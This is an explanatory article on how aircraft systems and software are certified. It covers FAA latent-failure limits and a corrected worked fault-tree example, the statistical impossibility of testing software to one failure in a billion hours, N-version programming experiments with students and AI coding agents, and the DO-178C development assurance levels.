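
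Particular risk analysis starts from events outside the systems, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning, a fire or fragments from a fast-rotating machine. For each event, engineers trace everything it could damage, directly or indirectly, and check whether it could disable parts that the fault tree treats as independent.

Common mode analysis checks each combination of failures in the fault tree for a common cause that could produce all of them. Such causes include a mistake in a shared specification, a manufacturing defect, the same maintenance error on both channels, and heat or vibration that affects both. The analysis also covers software errors, although no failure rate describes them.

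Traverse and colleagues at Airbus report that an A320 in service lost both of its elevator and aileron computers on one flight after the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose abnormally. They link the loss to a component in one batch of the computers. Having two computers of the same type gave no protection against this cause. The A320 also has spoiler and elevator computers of a different design, and the Airbus engineers cite the incident as evidence that using two types is worthwhile.

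Keeping the types different takes deliberate effort. As the number of electronics suppliers shrinks, two design teams working separately become more likely to choose the same component. Airbus therefore started having the teams agree to choose different ones.

Aging can also make failures less independent. Two similar parts that carry similar loads from the day the aircraft enters service may wear out at about the same time. If this wear could lead to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, either directly or together with one other failure, the FAA asks applicants to allow for it when they schedule maintenance.

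### Latent failures

In the two-channel aircraft, both channels were known to be working at the start of each flight. Suppose instead that the second channel is a standby whose failures are hidden, and that a mechanic tests it every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, the chance that the standby has failed is about 10⁻⁵ × 1,000, or 1 in 100. Multiplying this by the chance that the first channel fails during a flight gives 10⁻² × 4 × 10⁻⁵ = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The average over the whole interval is about half that, because the standby is less likely to have failed just after a test, but it is still 50 times the limit.

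The best remedy is to make the failure visible, for example with a reliable monitor that alerts the crew. Where that is impractical, the FAA prefers automatic power-up tests or pilot checks over maintenance at long intervals. Each Airbus flight-control computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and disconnects its outputs if the two channels' results differ significantly. Traverse and colleagues explain that Airbus also keeps standby computers powered so that dormant faults are detected.

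The FAA's 2022 proposal would have limited the probability of every significant latent failure to 1 in 1,000 between inspections, unless the applicant proved this impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to a latent failure that could cause harm only in combination with three or four others. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance, where meeting it is one way to show that an applicant has minimised a latent failure. The FAA also accepts longer inspection intervals where more frequent checks would require complicated work beside the runway or at the gate and increase the risk of maintenance mistakes.

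The figure stayed in the rule for catastrophic failure conditions that need only two failures. There it caps the combined probability of the latent failures that could pair with each active one. That part of the rule also requires the remaining risk after any one latent failure to be remote, which means on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.

The general limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour still applies, and it is often stricter than the two latent-failure limits. A combination at both of those limits would have a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times too high. The FAA notes that if the latent probability is 1 in 1,000, the active failure can occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the active failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the latent probability can be at most 1 in 10,000. For the standby channel above, that would mean a test every 10 hours.

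### A worked example from the FAA

Appendix D of the FAA's circular contains an imaginary fault tree for one catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft with an average flight of 2.5 hours. The tree has ten basic failures, with labels that start with A for active failures and L for latent ones.

| Failure | Rate per hour | Exposure time (hours) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A001 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
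| A002 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A003 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 1.625 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A004 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A005 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| L001 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| L002 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| L003 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| L004 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| L005 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

These failures form seven minimal cut sets. Multiplying the probabilities in each gives the following results.

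| Cut set | Failures | Probability per flight | Latent-failure limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A001, L001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Fails: latent probability is 4 in 1,000 |
| 2 | A002, L003 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: remaining risk is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| 3 | A004, L003 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: remaining risk is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| 4 | A004, L005 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes |
| 5 | A002, A005 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Do not apply: no latent failure |
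| 6 | A003, L004 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | Passes |
| 7 | A002, L001, L002 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Do not apply: three failures |
| Total | | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | |

Dividing the total by 2.5 hours gives 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, so the failure condition meets the limit of 10⁻⁹. The design still does not comply, because three of its combinations fail the latent-failure limits.

Cut set 1 fails because L001 can stay hidden for 1,000 hours. The active failure that would complete the combination is rare, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the average risk remains low. But by the end of the interval, the chance that an aircraft is flying with L001 present is 4 in 1,000, four times the limit. Testing for L001 every 250 hours would reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, which meets the limit.

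More frequent testing would not fix cut sets 2 and 3 in the same way. The limit on remaining risk requires the applicant to assume that L003 has already occurred, however unlikely that is. Either A002 or A004 would then be catastrophic, and their combined rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The engineers would have to make those active failures rarer, add another layer of protection or find L003 before it lasts more than one flight. L003 can currently stay hidden for 10 hours, or four average flights.

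The FAA's published example contains mistakes. In two places, it gives a failure rate as 10⁶ per hour instead of 10⁻⁶. It also labels several probabilities for a whole flight as probabilities per flight hour. For the combined risk from A002 and A004, it adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and compares the sum with the hourly limit without first dividing by 2.5.

After the units are corrected, the same combinations fail, but one comes closer to passing. The FAA rejects cut set 2 because A002 alone occurs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate is within the factor of two the FAA allows for a remote condition, so A002 alone would be borderline. Adding A004 puts the remaining risk clearly over the limit.

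### Where the failure rates come from

The preferred source for a part's failure rate is the service history of the same or similar parts in a similar environment. The FAA wants the rate for mature parts, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in, because the usual formula assumes a constant rate. If wear raises the rate during the aircraft's life, the applicant may have to set an age at which airlines replace the part.

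New technology may have little service history. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review of the FAA's method for assessing risks in aircraft already in service, suggests adding models of the physical mechanisms behind a failure when data on the part are missing or insufficient. The National Academies also recommended guidance on agreements for monitoring aircraft in service, partly to supply data on constant failure rates and wear.

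Errors in the rates matter more when several failures have to combine. If the true failure rate of each channel in the two-channel aircraft were three times the estimate, the probability of losing both would be nine times as high, at 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour instead of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. That exceeds the 10⁻⁹ limit by more than the factor of three that the FAA allows.

Some calculations also depend on the probability of an outside condition, and estimates of it can differ widely. The FAA lists two figures for how often an aircraft gets into a situation that requires a stall warning. The older figure is once in 100 flights, and the newer one, from research by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, is 2,500 times lower, at four times in a million flights. If the warning system were inoperative on one flight in 10,000, the probability of needing the warning and not getting it would be 10⁻⁶ per flight with the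 older figure and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the newer one.

Applicants have to justify their data and assumptions, including the assumption that failures are independent. If they cannot validate data or an assumption that determines whether the design passes, the FAA expects them to make the analysis or the design more conservative, or to show that the conclusion holds across the range of uncertainty. Applicants that start with conservative assumptions can later use data from aircraft in service to justify longer intervals between checks.

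### Mandatory maintenance checks

A calculation that assumes a test every 250 hours is valid only if airlines carry out the test. The applicant can make such a test a certification maintenance requirement, which is a condition of the aircraft's approval and is listed among the airworthiness limitations in the maintenance instructions. Applicants had long used these requirements before the FAA formally added them to the systems rule in 2024.

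The safety analysis produces a list of candidate maintenance tasks, and a committee of experts then decides which must be mandatory. Several manufacturers wanted the FAA to limit the mandatory tasks to catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. The FAA refused, because a major failure condition may also need a mandatory task if nothing else in the maintenance instructions covers it.

The probability formula gives the longest acceptable interval as P/λ, where λ is the latent failure's rate and P is its allowed probability. For L001, that is 10⁻³ / (4 × 10⁻⁶) = 250 hours. The FAA allows small adjustments and occasional short extensions because the rates behind the intervals are uncertain.

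Some latent failures are found only when a workshop tests equipment that has been removed for repair. The applicant can count those tests if it shows in the safety assessment that airlines remove the equipment often enough. It has to support this assumption because more reliable equipment would be removed less often, and a latent failure could then go undetected for longer.

### Final system assessment

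The system safety assessment collects the evidence for the design that the manufacturer will build. It describes the system and its parts, gives the class and probability of each failure condition, and records the sources of the failure rates and the precautions against common causes. It also lists anything the crew or mechanics must do for the result to hold. For example, if the calculation assumes that pilots will respond to a warning, the FAA expects the manufacturer to verify that the warning appears when needed, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably act in time. Specialists review these points, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests.

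Each system usually has its own assessment. The applicant then examines these together in an aircraft safety assessment, which is meant to catch failures that cross from one system to another. For pitch control, the applicant considers the flight-control computers together with the electrical power, hydraulic pressure and sensor data they depend on.

A company that later changes the aircraft has to assess how the change affects the original safety assessment, even if the result is only a statement that the old analysis still applies. A company other than the original manufacturer may not have that analysis, because the manufacturer can refuse to share proprietary data. The other company might then have to recreate the assessment for every part that its modification changes or affects.

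## Can a failure rate of one in a billion hours be measured by testing?

No manufacturer can measure a rate this low by testing before an aircraft enters service, because it would have to run the system for about three billion hours without a failure. Fault trees avoid this problem only for parts that fail independently and at known rates. Software faults are design errors, and every copy of a program has the same ones. Researchers have therefore asked whether anyone could test software to the same limit, and whether other evidence could make up for insufficient testing.

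### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a test of that length would have had only a 5 percent chance of ending without a failure:

e^(−λt) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) / t ≈ 3 / t

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system has to run without failure for a time t of 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. For 99 percent confidence, the factor of 3 rises to 4.6, and the test takes more than 520,000 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same factor. If the system fails once during the test, the 95 percent bound rises from 3/t to about 4.7/t.

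| Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed (95%) | Time on one rig | Time on ten rigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 3.4 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 340 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 34,000 years |

The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester believed before the test.

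### More rigs and faster tests

If the failure rate is constant, an hour on one rig counts as much as an hour on another. A thousand rigs would cut the test to 340 years, and finishing in five years would take about 68,000 rigs. A five-year test would still miss the failures of a part that wears out after ten years. With software, each rig also needs different inputs, because identical copies given the same inputs repeat the same test.

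The best-known analysis of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA. They began with black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. They set the required failure probability at 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. A test that could reliably tell such a system from one ten times worse would have to continue until the third failure, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

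They also considered accelerated testing, where the time needed depends on how many inputs the system receives per hour of operation and how quickly a tester can run each one. At a tenth of a second per input, testing to their requirement would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, and 32 years for one that receives an input every hour. Flight-control computers process at least ten inputs a second, so testing them at that speed is no faster than real time.

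A thousand modern computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would get through three billion hours in about four months. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the result would be valid only if the test inputs had the same distribution as the inputs in service and the testers detected every failure. Suppose the software fails on one combination of inputs, which occurs once in 100 million flight hours. If the simulator never produces that combination, the software could pass three billion simulated hours with a true failure rate ten times the limit.

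Ladkin and Littlewood describe a real case of software with a hidden dependence on GPS signals. The developer had tried to avoid any such dependence and assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

### Fixing faults during the test

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so the program improves as the test goes on. A reliability growth model extrapolates this improvement to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli asked whether such models could shorten the test enough to make it practical.

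They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their requirement allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, the times ranged from 19 to 66 years.

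Reliability growth slows because testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

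A repair can also introduce a new fault, and data from before the repair cannot rule that out. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free time since the last change.

### Voting between separately written programs

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining independent parts. The software equivalent is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output.

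Butler and Finelli considered three programs that each run once a second and fail on one execution in a million. About five weeks of testing without a failure would support that rate for each program at 95 percent confidence. If the programs fail independently, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, they calculate, the system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

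For two programs A and B, the probability of a joint failure has two parts:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)]

The bracketed term is zero if the programs fail independently. Testers can estimate P(A) and P(B), but they can measure the bracketed term only by observing joint failures. The voting system fails whenever two programs fail together, so its failure probability can be 10⁻⁹ only if the joint failure probability of every pair is 10⁻⁹ or lower. Measuring that joint probability directly takes as long as testing the whole system.

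A long test without joint failures can be misleading. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, each pair of programs would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 years of testing has only about an 8 percent chance of producing a joint failure. The testers would probably conclude that the programs were independent and underestimate the risk several hundredfold.

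Butler and Finelli also considered a more general model that would calculate how often programs fail together from quantities that testers can measure. The formula can't be derived from physical laws, because programming errors come from human reasoning. Researchers could check a formula only on programs unreliable enough to fail together during an experiment, and would then have to extrapolate to much more reliable ones. Experiments can therefore disprove the assumption that programs fail independently, but can't confirm it at the reliability levels aircraft need.

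### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the most famous test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

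Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

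About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. In a preliminary analysis, the faults that programs had in common all occurred at both universities, so shared teaching did not explain them.

Variation in difficulty can produce the same effect even if the programmers don't influence each other. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and the two fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million that independence would imply.

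The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Over a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs, even across different agents and languages, made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that encloses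 them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had none. But 10,296 of those 11,844 groups included at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed on their own, which guaranteed that the group wouldn't fail either. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the errors of one very bad program but not the mistake that several programs shared.

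Even a perfect score over a million inputs supports a failure rate of only about three in a million per input.

### How much the tester already has to believe

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the results. They represented the prior by a gamma distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

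R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

To represent a tester with no useful prior knowledge, they treated all failure rates as equally plausible, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running for another million. Testers would need to observe a billion hours without failure before the system had an even chance of running for another billion.

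A strong prior gives a much better result, but most of the confidence in that result then comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester needs a 50 percent chance that the system will last a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. One prior that meets this requirement already puts the chance at 46 percent before the test, which raises it to 50 percent.

### Evidence from earlier products

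Engineers seldom start from ignorance. They may have used the same methods to build similar systems that worked well for years. Littlewood and Strigini accepted such a record as evidence of a new system's reliability but found that it adds little. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. "Success" here means that the product reached the required reliability, which few projects have enough operating data to show.

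The calculation also assumes that the new product belongs to the same class as the old ones. For software, there is no accepted way to measure how similar two products are. Littlewood and Strigini asked, for example, whether experience with an automatic landing system should count as experience with fly-by-wire controls, and if so, how much.

Mathematical proof can also add confidence by showing that a program matches its formal specification, but the proof may contain an error or the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining proof, testing and a good development record would justify somewhat stronger claims, but not ones near 10⁻⁹.

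In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their argument about twenty years after first submitting it and found its main message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but confidence now depended on the test equipment and the method for judging whether each answer is right. They were disappointed that industry had collected so little data about which development methods work. For example, nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

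By then, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for the earlier Sizewell B station. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that, if they were starting again, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claimed failure rate. They also wanted assessors to treat good development practice as evidence that software may have no faults, instead of converting it directly into a failure rate.

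### Software that may have no faults

Unlike a pump, a program does not wear out. If it has no faults, it will not fail however long it runs, so a high probability that it has no faults can support claims about its reliability over very long periods.

Littlewood had earlier applied this idea to a complex main system with a simple backup. The main system might fail on one demand in 10,000, which is a testable figure. Engineers might also be 99 percent sure, from a proof, that the backup has no faults. To be cautious, Littlewood assumed that a faulty backup would fail every time the main system did:

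P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(backup has a fault) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

This calculation still assumes that a failure of the main system is independent of whether the backup contains a fault. Littlewood considers this more plausible than assuming that two programs fail independently. To reach 10⁻⁹ with the same main system, engineers would have to be 99.999 percent sure that the backup was perfect.

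Conservative Bayesian inference extends this approach to cases where an assessor can justify only a few beliefs, such as an 80 percent chance that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The assessor considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general formula for this worst case.

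Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the software is fault-free and assumes nothing about its failure rate if it does have faults. By that formula, after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t failure-free hours is at least 97 percent, compared with 50 percent under Littlewood and Strigini's prior of ignorance. The chance of running without failure stays at or above 90 percent over any longer period.

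The remaining 10 percent still matters for a limit of 10⁻⁹. In the worst case, the expected failure rate after t failure-free hours is about 0.04/t. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take about 40 million failure-free hours. That is 25 times fewer than under the prior of ignorance, but still about 4,500 years on one rig. A single failure would also prove the software was not fault-free and remove the basis for the claim.

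If the assessor cannot claim a real chance that the system will never fail, the conservative method can require more testing than an ordinary Bayesian calculation. Salako and Muhammad compared the two for a system that needed a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An ordinary calculation that treated all failure probabilities as equally likely required 4,602 demands without failure. The conservative calculation, in which the assessor specified only parts of the same prior, required 46,861. They concluded that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often still infeasible, and that when the method supports such claims, the assessor's stated beliefs strongly influence the result.

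Recent work has found other ways that an apparently cautious calculation can be too optimistic. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) showed that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found a similar problem with incomplete records. A self-driving car's safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, an assessor who tries to interpret it cautiously may still overstate the software's reliability.

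Salako and Muhammad also describe confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. Operators start with limited use, and each period without failure supports somewhat longer or wider use. This limits the early risk, but most of the evidence is collected while carrying the public.

### The level that testing can support

Ten rigs running for five years without a failure would give a 95 percent bound of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A hundred rigs running for ten years would give 3 × 10⁻⁷. Testing in real time can therefore support a rate of around 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure condition, and an exceptionally large programme might reach 10⁻⁶. The limit for catastrophic conditions is at least a thousand times lower than either of these rates.

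Testing is more practical for systems that act only on demand, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor, because testers can run many demands quickly. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood reports a test of that size on the main protection software at Sizewell B. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, no one could assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

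Later writers often attributed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to Littlewood and Strigini, who rejected that reading in 2011. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

Aircraft in service eventually accumulate far more hours than any test. But if the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft completed its 60 million hours without a particular failure condition occurring, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate would still be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit.

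## How is software approved when no failure rate can be given for it?

Regulators approve aircraft software by checking how its developers specified, wrote and tested it. The applicant does not have to give a probability that the software will fail. The worst failure the software could cause determines how strict the checks are.

Software does not wear out, but it may contain a mistake that has no effect until certain conditions trigger it. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give two examples. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without trouble and fail the next day.

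Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should not treat software failures as random. Ladkin and Littlewood, whose paper they criticise, accept that a program always fails in the same way when the same circumstances recur. They argue that the failures are still random to an observer, because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. That argument is reasonable for a fault triggered by a rare combination of wind and airspeed, but much less so for the calendar fault, which would affect every aircraft in the fleet on the same day.

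### Design errors in a fault tree

In the two-channel pitch control described earlier, independent hardware failures disable both channels at a rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If both channels run the same program, one design error can also stop both at once. The fault tree would then need a separate entry for that error, with its own probability, directly below the loss of pitch control.

There is no agreed way to assign that probability. Entering zero would assume that the program is perfect. A value of 10⁻⁸ per hour would make software 25 times as large a contributor as the hardware and put the design at about ten times the limit, and no practical test could show that the true rate was lower. Applicants therefore leave design errors out of the calculation and deal with them separately.

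The FAA expects applicants to consider errors in requirements, design and implementation as possible common causes of failure. Exhaustive testing can find these errors in a simple system, but a complex one may have too many states to test, or no way to list them all. The FAA then accepts development assurance, a planned set of activities that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors.

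Engineers can still classify the effects of a software failure without knowing which line of code might be wrong. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns of windshear (a sudden change in wind) ahead of the aircraft. Its software may be complex, but only a few kinds of failure matter: a false alert, misleading information or no warning.

### Development assurance levels

The main guideline for aircraft and their systems is SAE's ARP4754. For software it is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. The FAA recognises both. Software has a level based on the severity of the failure conditions it could cause or contribute to, and the developer has to meet the objectives for that level.

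| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

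An objective describes a result, such as tests that cover every requirement, and leaves the method to the developer. Level A has two more objectives than level B, but many more of its objectives need an independent check. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) lists 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for levels A to D in the previous version, DO-178B.

ARP4754 relaxes the required development levels somewhat for independent parts. If a catastrophic failure condition can arise only from errors in both of two independently developed parts, the applicant may develop one part to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. A fault tree combines two independent failures in a similar way, but it uses probabilities.

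Regulators consider software as part of the aircraft and do not certify it on its own, according to *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), a slide presentation from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins. Rushby explains that many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that seem separate, and that these are visible only in a complete aircraft or engine.

### Tracing, review and structural coverage

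Developers link each system requirement to the software requirements that implement it, and then to the code and the tests. Anyone can follow the links forward to find requirements that have no code, which are missing functions, or backward to find code that has no requirement and may do something nobody intended.

Where an objective calls for independence, someone other than the author has to do the check. Engineers employed by the manufacturers and approved by the FAA do much of the agency's oversight. Rushby notes that this may look like a conflict of interest, but that these engineers can know a system better than an outsider would.

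Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Here is an invented example for spoilers, the panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing:

```
if (weight_on_wheels && (wheels_spinning || pilot_override))
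    deploy_spoilers();
```

The symbol && means "and", and || means "or". Four tests are enough:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Pilot override | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 alone runs every statement, which would satisfy level C. Adding test 2 produces both outcomes of the decision, as level B requires. Level A requires all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the wheel rotation, and tests 3 and 4 only in the override.

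If the programmer had reversed the override by writing `!pilot_override`, where ! means "not", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but in test 3 the spoilers would deploy when they should stay down. The method also remains practical for larger decisions, since one with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need as few as 11 tests.

Rushby points out that this coverage test has two less obvious purposes. It checks that the requirements are detailed enough, because tests written from them can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are almost as detailed as the code. It also reveals code that doesn't come from any requirement. DO-178B did not state these purposes, so a company could propose a substitute that tested the code thoroughly without serving them.

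None of these checks would reliably catch a wrong requirement. When an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993, one contributing factor, according to Daniels and Tudor, was a requirement that both main landing gear legs register weight before the spoilers and thrust reversers could deploy. The software correctly implemented this requirement, which delayed the spoilers and reversers. Rushby found that essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. If so, the checks on code work well, and the weak point is translating the aircraft's needs into software requirements.

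### Level A is not a failure rate

Nobody has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for level A software. People often describe it as having that rate because a catastrophic failure condition requires both level A and the limit of 10⁻⁹. In a passage of DO-178C that Daniels and Tudor quote, RTCA states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Safety analysts therefore cannot enter a level in a fault tree as if it were a hardware failure rate.

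RTCA also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, such as how quickly testers find defects, because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

By contrast, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, links the highest of its four levels to a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, found very little empirical evidence that following such a standard produces software with a failure rate that low.

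### Does a stricter process make failure less likely?

Aviation's limits are failure rates, but the objectives in DO-178C are about correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. Rushby wrote in *Scientific Certification* that standards of this kind offer "no causal or evidential link" between the prescribed processes and the safety goals.

Rushby's proposed solution, which builds on work by Littlewood and others, is to estimate the probability that the software is perfect, meaning free of any fault that could cause a safety failure. Software can be correct without being perfect, because correct software may faithfully implement a bad requirement. On this view, a stricter process makes perfection more likely, and the chance of failure has an upper bound:

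P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and ask for enough testing to show that its chance of failing is below about 1 in 1,000. Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the probability of failure depends entirely on the chance that the software is imperfect. To support a figure of 10⁻⁹, the development process would have to reduce that chance to about one in a billion.

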